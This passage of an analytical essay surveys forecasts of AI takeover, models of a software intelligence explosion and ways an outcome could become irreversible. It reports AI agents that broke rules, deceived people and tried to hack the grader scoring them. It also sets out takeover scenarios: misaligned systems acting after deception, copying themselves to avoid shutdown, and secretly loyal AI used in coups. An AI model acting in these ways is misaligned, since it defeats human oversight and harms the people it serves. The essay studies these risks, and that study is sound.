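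The claim that the outcome would be bad depends most on the training step, for which the evidence is less complete. The incidents show that current AI systems will break rules, attack outsiders and deceive people to finish a task or get a good score. But hacking a company to pass a test does not show that an AI wants lasting power over anyone. Christiano's argument also requires that a much more capable score-seeker would see human control as an obstacle worth removing. That is plausible, because people who can correct or switch off a system can also lower its score, but nobody has observed it at that scale. Christiano does not treat failure as certain, though he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

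### Hinton and the heads of the AI companies

In Toronto, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, though he gave no date, and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared the task to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison omits that people, unlike the child, design and train the system they are trying to control. Hinton replies that current training produces answers people like but does not ensure that the system has the goals they intended.

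Hinton also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement gives no probability of disaster, so people with very different forecasts could sign it.

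Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the grader that was scoring them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability for this event, which is much smaller than the takeover Christiano discusses because people could still be in charge afterwards.

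In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he thought, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed only to the first.

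At the end of November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI without people. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and thought that the right choices could make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), arguing that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Both men accept that the danger is near, but they disagree about whether making superintelligence safe needs a year or two of extra work or many more.

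Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the most sweeping claim with the least detail. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", and with good governance people could in theory have anything else. He also thought life might not be very different in the most important ways, because people would still love their families and swim in lakes. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he told a podcast that the world was now in the singularity and that this would be "hugely positive". ABC News defines the singularity as the threshold where AI can improve itself.

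OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sounded more cautious six weeks later. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki as saying that recursive self-improvement is a few years away, that nobody is prepared for it, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if it needs to. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the world is already in the singularity, while Pachocki expects full self-improvement later. They may agree on the facts and differ only in terminology. OpenAI reported that its agents did three days of work for every one its human researchers did, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Altman can call that the singularity even if Pachocki reserves "self-improvement" for a process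 that no longer needs the humans.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all posted in support of Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Supporting a slower pace is a judgment about policy and does not commit Hassabis to Amodei's timeline of six to twelve months.

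### The case that institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the label allows for enormous effects. But they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future.

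Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often conflate. Researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations decide to use the products and change how they work. Each stage can only go so fast. A better model can appear in months, but the economy changes only at the last stage, which was slow and uncertain in earlier technological revolutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They call this their median outcome, give no probabilities, and do not claim that progress will stop afterwards.

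After the release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that disappointment with the model was a poor reason to agree with them. An impressive new model would not refute their view either.

They also warn that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse, because the real harms would resemble those of past technologies, such as inequality. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

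In their restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept more of the case for rapid progress. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected a fast takeoff and called superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The 2026 essay describes advanced AI as transformative, predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and treats self-improvement as something to measure. It still argues that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities will.

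Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They argue that many company heads, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks. These critics see slowing AI progress as the main way to stay safe. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and resist even self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, AI might find drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make the trials faster, rather than end the discussion there as some people do.

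Slow adoption is a good answer to predictions of sudden abundance, but a weaker answer to Christiano, because his scenario does not depend on hospitals or law firms adopting anything. The adopters in his scenario are the AI companies, which already use AI in their own research, and a stolen or escaped system would not need customers at all. Slow institutions could even add to the danger if they react too late. Bottlenecks could still save people in his scenario, but they would have to slow AI research itself or make it hard in practice to overpower a government.

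Kapoor and colleagues do have an argument about AI research that bears on Christiano's. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer or an expert can easily verify success and open-ended tasks where nobody can. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano are easy to verify, since a proof is either right or wrong, so they are poor evidence that AI can choose a promising research direction. METR's finding is harder for the critics to dismiss, because it concerns the actual pace of AI progress at a company, whatever mix of human and machine work produced it. If AI agents start producing open-ended research that experts accept, the critics will lose their best reason for doubting the first step of Christiano's argument.

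### What each side has to gain

When an AI company says its product may soon outthink everyone, it is also telling investors that the product is valuable and governments that it is strategic. When Amodei published an earlier essay on AI risk in January 2026, the business site Quartz called it a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Strict rules might also benefit a leading company if smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The timing also invites suspicion. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November, which was ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown.

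The warnings can also hurt AI companies by encouraging lawmakers to restrict the business and giving employees a reason to leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the race to build more powerful AI threatened humanity's existence. And if a company is about to go on sale to investors, asking for legal limits on how fast it may improve its product gives them a reason to pay less for its shares.

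We can therefore judge speakers' sincerity better by what they give up than by how alarming their words are. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators requires it to give up some secrecy whatever its rivals do, while someone who calls for everyone to slow down together gives up nothing until the others agree. Amodei concedes a deeper conflict in his strategy, because Anthropic has more influence on safety when it leads the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

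Wilkins makes a similar criticism of Christiano, asking why someone who believed these things would sit on OpenAI's board instead of ripping out the wires. One answer is that a board member may be able to change what the company does. Christiano said that joining was not a particular endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's current safety practices. He has since urged the industry, including OpenAI, to stop improving its algorithms, which seems unlikely to serve the company's commercial interest.

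The critics also have a stake in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the 2025 essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it, began turning it into a book, and in November 2026 founded a research organisation with "bottlenecks" in its name. They would lose a good deal of standing if AI overcame those bottlenecks.

None of this shows who is right. If a company would announce a decisive moment whether or not one was coming, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence either way. Self-interest can therefore make testimony worthless, but it doesn't make the opposite view more likely. Better evidence comes from people who can check the companies' claims independently, such as outside testers and expert reviewers.

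The table sets out the main claims with their conditions.

| Who and when | Claim | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% within a year | None; higher at full speed |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 50% within three years | Companies develop AI as fast as they can |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows down |
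| Hinton, November 2026 | Superintelligence that nobody knows how to control | Closer than he had believed | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | 6 to 12 months; no probability | Capabilities keep accelerating and alignment does not improve |
| Altman, July 2026 | The singularity, with very good results | Already under way | None in July; good governance in his 2025 essay |
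| Pachocki, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | A few years | None |
| Hassabis, September 2026 | AI development should slow down | None | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban on developing superintelligence | None | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Transformative economic and social effects, with people in control | Decades; median outcome | No fast takeoff |
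| Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 | Rapid AI progress but slower social change | None | Human and organisational change remains the main limit |

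## How AI research could speed itself up

Christiano's near dates depend on AI research speeding itself up. The idea dates back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet answered that diminishing returns would hold the process back, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts.

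In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put both sides into one equation and conclude that Good was too confident. Machines could do all the research on their successors and still make slower progress every year if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

### The feedback loop

AI improves when companies use more computing power or researchers write better software. "Software" here means everything except the chips: the model's design, the training method, the data and the surrounding tools. More chips require factories and power stations, which take years to build, while better software requires only ideas and experiments. Most of the theory therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays the same.

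Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company has one AI system that can do every part of the research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the system needs only half the computing power, so the company can run two copies on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

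Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The second, third and fourth doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The loop speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

A real company would start with far more than one AI researcher. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first fully automated researchers might have to reason at great length to match a few seconds of expert thought, so the copies could accomplish much less than the same number of human experts.

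### The threshold at r = 1

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well people work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

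While humans do the research, I grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, I is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing I with a multiple of A gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research, and the threshold between the two cases is r = 1. This ratio is also the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI can do all the research and r is above 1, the system has passed a tipping point in the strict sense, because progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people.

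With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is about 0.89 if r is 1.2 and about 1.19 if r is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings completed | Software level compared with the start | Months needed at r = 1.2 | Months needed at r = 1 | Months needed at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 24 | 30 | 44 |
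| 10 | about 1,000 times | 38 | 60 | 148 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 50 | 120 | 983 |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 53 | 180 | 5,709 |

At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. The total is 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months with the unrounded ratio, so in this idealised case infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. The cases look similar at first and differ enormously later, so a few years of data on the early doublings might not be enough to tell which case applies.

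The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but other quantities determine how fast. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.2, the series takes about 107 months instead of 55. If λ keeps its original value but the first doubling takes one month instead of six, the series takes about nine months. A very short first doubling is possible because automation would add a huge number of researchers at once. Forethought guesses that when this happens, the doubling time could fall from about six months to one or two.

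Even a feedback loop that eventually slows down could therefore produce rapid progress for a while. If r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the software would become about 32 times as good in 300 days before progress slowed to a more familiar pace.

No real system could complete infinitely many doublings. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, and any piece of research needs some minimum number of operations. As software approaches that minimum, r must fall, and it reaches zero at the minimum because more research can't make the software any more efficient.

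Forethought sees no good reason to think the limit lies just above human ability. People vary widely in ability, and training the first automated researchers will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the distance to the limit separately from r, because that distance determines how far an explosion could go. Some components can improve only a little, and Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve only twofold.

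### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r for fully automated research, so researchers estimate it from data on human research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For algorithms in general, Forethought compares efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, though Forethought advises readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

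Erdil and colleagues apply more careful statistics to Stockfish, a free and constantly updated chess program. They track how much less computing power each version from 2013 to 2024 needed to play as well as earlier ones. For image recognition, they use the number of researchers in the field as the input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) blame flawed data and models for experts' disagreement about a software explosion.

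The economist Karthik Tadepalli points out that the usual figures are for the cost of training AI, but the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on the cost of running them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore starts from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions and combines it with three estimates from training. Efficiency by this measure grew at a rate of 0.92 a year and staff at leading AI companies at 0.86, so r, the ratio of the two, is 1.07.

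| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI software, based on image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
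| All AI software, with growing computing power | None given | 1–4 | Forethought |
| All AI software, with fixed computing power | None given | 0.5–2 | Forethought |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values both above and below it. Forethought adjusts its range twice, both times by judgment. It raises the range to 1–4 because efficiency figures miss new capabilities and improvements made after training, then lowers it because past progress relied on growing computing power.

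The statistical ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the right things were measured. For chess software, research input could mean the few people who write the best program or everyone who works on game-playing AI. The first group can grow much faster than the second when a field is young, so counting only that group lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming research effort has no effect. An explosion therefore remains possible, but these estimates don't show whether it is likely or unlikely.

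### What could slow the loop down

The oldest objection to an explosion is that ideas get harder to find. But β already represents this difficulty, so an r above 1 means the loop overcomes it. The objection adds something new only if the difficulty will grow faster than it has in the past. That could happen, because some of the easiest improvements work only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

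AI researchers need computer chips to test their ideas. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. If thinking and experiments are substitutes, a million AI researchers could get by with few chips by choosing and designing their experiments better. If thinking and experiments are complements, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips to become available.

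Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies when the number of chips is fixed. With substitutes, the threshold is still r = 1. With complements, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

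They then tried to measure which case is real, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how much more computing power per researcher the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages. This response is called the elasticity of substitution, and it is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Their first model gave 2.58, which would mean thinking could easily replace computing power. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean thinking could not replace computing power at all.

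The two models give different results because one is based on raw computing power and the other on experiments the size of the latest AI models. Raw computing power became much cheaper, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budget on it, as buyers do when a cheaper substitute is available. Experiments the size of the latest AI models became more expensive relative to researchers because those models grew so fast, yet the companies still spent a growing share on them, as buyers do with something they cannot replace. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research computing power was always a third of what it used for training. Their result is weak evidence for either case, but it shows that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading AI models.

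Forethought argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments may not hold back AI research. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4 itself. But if experiments must grow along with the leading models, more efficient training does not help, because companies will use the computing power it saves to build more powerful models, which will need larger experiments. Predicting large results from small runs does help, but only by a fixed factor, so researchers would have to keep getting better at it to avoid the bottleneck permanently.

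A fixed supply of chips might also limit which improvements are useful. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If only that factor of 2.6 counted, growth in efficiency would be 0.09 a year and r would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers had reason to look for improvements that suited large models, because companies were building ever larger ones. Researchers might have found other improvements if the supply of chips had stopped growing.

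**Retraining.** Training a leading model from scratch can take months. If every improvement required a new model, the loop could advance only one training run at a time, however many AI researchers the company had. Forethought replies that some improvements need little or no retraining, and that companies can shorten the runs. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make each run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. Shortening the runs leaves less of the gain for improving the model's ability, so Forethought expects retraining to delay an explosion but probably not to prevent one.

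In the r = 1.2 example above, doublings take longer than a month for nearly four years, so retraining would matter mainly towards the end. If the first doubling took a month, retraining would matter almost at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between research and deployment in its model, in which self-amplifying progress starts at a stability threshold rather than at any particular level of intelligence.

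**Tasks without clear grading.** If AI does best on tasks that are easy to check, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, it will speed up AI research unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process, then progress slows until the other parts improve. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of running a model and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half.

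Tadepalli builds this limit into the theory by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. The standard equation doesn't distinguish between them, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

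To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. The returns on capability are 3.45, well above 1, compared with the table's figure of 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. Only the returns on efficiency failed to exceed 1 in 37%, and only those on capability in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence.

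The last figure is no reason for reassurance about tasks that are hard to grade, because the calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A short task that calls for good judgment therefore counts as automated. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier, and the possibility of AI with better research judgment than any human, which makes it look harder.

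Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test the whole feedback loop without separately measuring each factor that slows it. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each model. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since early 2025. That figure relies on Anthropic employees' estimate that AI makes them four times as fast, which is probably exaggerated.

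The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If r were 2, which is within most of the published ranges, the threshold would be about 8% and the loop would already have passed it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising. They published in September 2026, before METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was progressing.

### From AI research to everything else

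All of this concerns AI that is good at AI research. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) might still be a mediocre lawyer or diplomat. Lifland and colleagues expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would excel in those fields too, to follow quickly. They predict SAR for 2027, so they also see a substantial chance of TED-AI before the end of that year.

Twelve days after they published that forecast, Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the forecast treats this step as just another milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress usually reject that assumption because they think the step depends on things AI researchers cannot produce by themselves, such as data from other fields. For example, a better training method lets a model learn more from existing records of how patients responded to a drug, but it cannot supply the results of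 a trial that nobody has run.

Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this kind plausible but does not claim to have shown that it exists. The objection about evidence is firmer. METR's report, the biggest single reason for the new forecast, is about how fast AI is automating AI research. Someone who already believed that progress would stall before it spread to other fields has no reason to change their mind because of it. This seems right, since the report can make an early SAR more likely, but estimating the time from SAR to TED-AI requires separate evidence.

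Cunningham and colleagues had already described how the objection could be true. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities contribute to the feedback loop, so AI could keep getting better at optimising AI while each improvement did less for its performance elsewhere, because it lacked the necessary data.

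They also describe the best reply to it. While trying to raise its test scores, a narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning on the job. It could then enter a new field and learn it much as a person does, so narrow progress would quickly become broad. Humans show that such learning is possible, since a medical student becomes a doctor after reading far less text than a language model does. But the student also spends years with patients and with senior colleagues who correct mistakes. Copies of an AI system could gain experience much faster than one student by sharing what they learned. They would still need access to patients, though, and some results would take months to appear regardless of the number of copies.

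The disagreement is therefore about how much outside experience a very good learner still needs. If AI kept improving in fields where work is hard to grade, without companies collecting much new data from those fields, that would support the short gap Lifland and colleagues expect. Rapid gains in coding and mathematics fit both views. Even if the gap were long, the danger Christiano describes would remain, because breaking into computers is a software task with a clear test of success. AI could become superhuman at it long before it matched the best doctors.

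## What could make an outcome hard to reverse

Even if r is above 1 and AI research speeds itself up, the result lasts only if something resists attempts to undo it. A company could still switch off its chips, or a government could order it to.

### A system with two stable states

The simplest model of such resistance is a single equation:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and h is pressure from outside. The x on the right is reinforcing feedback, which pushes the state away from zero. The −x³ is balancing feedback, which is stronger once x is far enough from zero. With no outside pressure, the system can rest at −1 or +1. It can also balance at 0, but any small push will move it away.

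*Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) uses this equation for parts of the climate, with −1 as the pre-industrial state and +1 as the state after tipping. For the Greenland ice sheet, h rises with global temperature. The reinforcing feedback comes from the height of the ice, because as the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster.

As h increases from zero, the lower resting state rises from −1 to about −0.58. Once h passes the square root of 4/27, or about 0.385, the lower state no longer exists and x moves to the upper one. The table shows where the system rests if h rises slowly to 0.4 and then falls again.

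| Step | Pressure h | Resting state x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.88 |
| 7 | −0.4 | −1.16 |

The pressure is zero at both step 1 and step 5, but the system is in opposite states. Mathematicians call this dependence on history "hysteresis." Removing the original pressure does not restore the old state. Restoring it takes a pressure of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction, so the change is hard to reverse but not impossible.

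Passing the threshold also does not make the change irreversible right away. The system takes time to move, and if h drops back to zero before x has passed 0, x returns to −1. Bdolach and colleagues describe something similar for Greenland, where the ice loss becomes irreversible if temperatures do not fall quickly enough after an overshoot.

For AI, x might represent how far machines have replaced people in running companies and governments, and h the competitive pressure to hand over more work. Neither has an agreed measure, so the model can't predict when a tipping point would come. But anyone who claims a change would be irreversible should be able to explain what would hold the new state in place after the original pressure had gone.

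### Early accidents and deliberate choices

An outcome can also last because of chance events near the beginning. The standard illustration is an urn named after George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the first three draws are all red, red has a 94% chance of ending up in the majority. By the thousandth draw, the colour of one ball changes the share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

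Brian Arthur studied a stronger effect called increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, so that one option may take nearly the whole market. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railways. Britain settled its "gauge war" by law in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make the British gauge the American standard. After that, any railway that switched gauge on its own would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

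People with political power chose the railway gauge, much as they chose which side of the road Europeans drive on. This is why Capoccia and Kelemen give more weight to powerful people's decisions during a critical juncture than to small accidents.

A period counts as a critical juncture only if more than one outcome was possible, which is hard to check because only one outcome happens. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing the decisions step by step and asking which alternatives the people involved could have chosen. They also warn against studying only cases that ended in change. Capoccia's research on Europe between the world wars covered democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed, which made it easier to see which decisions mattered.

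By this test, AI could be at a tipping point without being at a critical juncture. That would be true, for example, if competition forced every company to automate its research no matter what its managers or governments decided.

### Seizing power, by AI or with it

The most abrupt route to a lasting outcome is an AI takeover, to which Christiano gives about a 10% chance within a year. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual scenario as one in which AI systems with the wrong goals suddenly act to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. The result could last because these systems would have reason to stop people from regaining the ability to switch them off. They could also copy themselves to many places, so destroying one data centre would not remove them.

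Rivalry is the best reason to doubt that a single AI system could stay in charge. Several companies and countries have advanced AI, and a system that escaped from one of them would have to defeat the others or make deals with them. But rivalry protects people only if they still control some of the rivals. Otherwise, AI systems could compete indefinitely without people regaining influence. The outcome would then be irreversible for humanity even if no single AI system stayed in charge for long.

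A small group could also seize power with AI that obeyed them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, and argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace the people they need with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The head of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve someone else but have secret loyalties. Officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking.

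Some historical evidence suggests that other people are the main limit on a dictator. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) reports a calculation by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, so most dictatorships evidently end for other reasons. If AI removed a dictator's need for human supporters, it would remove a more important limit on their rule than death.

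But a ruler with a loyal robot army at home would still face rivals abroad. Hitler's regime was supposed to last a thousand years, but it ended after twelve because Germany lost a war. Davidson and colleagues want to preserve rivalry at home too, by giving several institutions access to the best AI and having governments buy critical systems from independent suppliers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A failed attempt at human dictatorship could therefore turn into an AI takeover.

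### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments can't run without them. In the US, workers have received about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers and officials, and soldiers can refuse orders.

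If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to the public. People might stay rich for a long time while their decisions mattered less and less.

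This would be hard to reverse because people would lose their means of forcing a change. A strike, for example, does little harm to a company that doesn't need workers. Remedies could also make people vulnerable in new ways. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Jedlička objects that this account includes only reinforcing feedback. People organise when they lose work or status, and their resistance can slow or redirect a change. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters' union demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in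 very different ways.

These examples suggest that resistance is likely, but they are weaker evidence that it would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and thinks AI could also create a powerful bloc of workers and investors who defend it because their income depends on it. The screenwriters had some leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance probably has its best chance while employers and governments still need people, so the outcome may depend on whether people recognise the danger before they lose that leverage.

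Differences between countries could make an outcome easier or harder to reverse. A country that kept people in charge would preserve an alternative for others to copy. But if keeping people in charge made it poorer or militarily weaker, its government would face the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Institutions that AI could preserve

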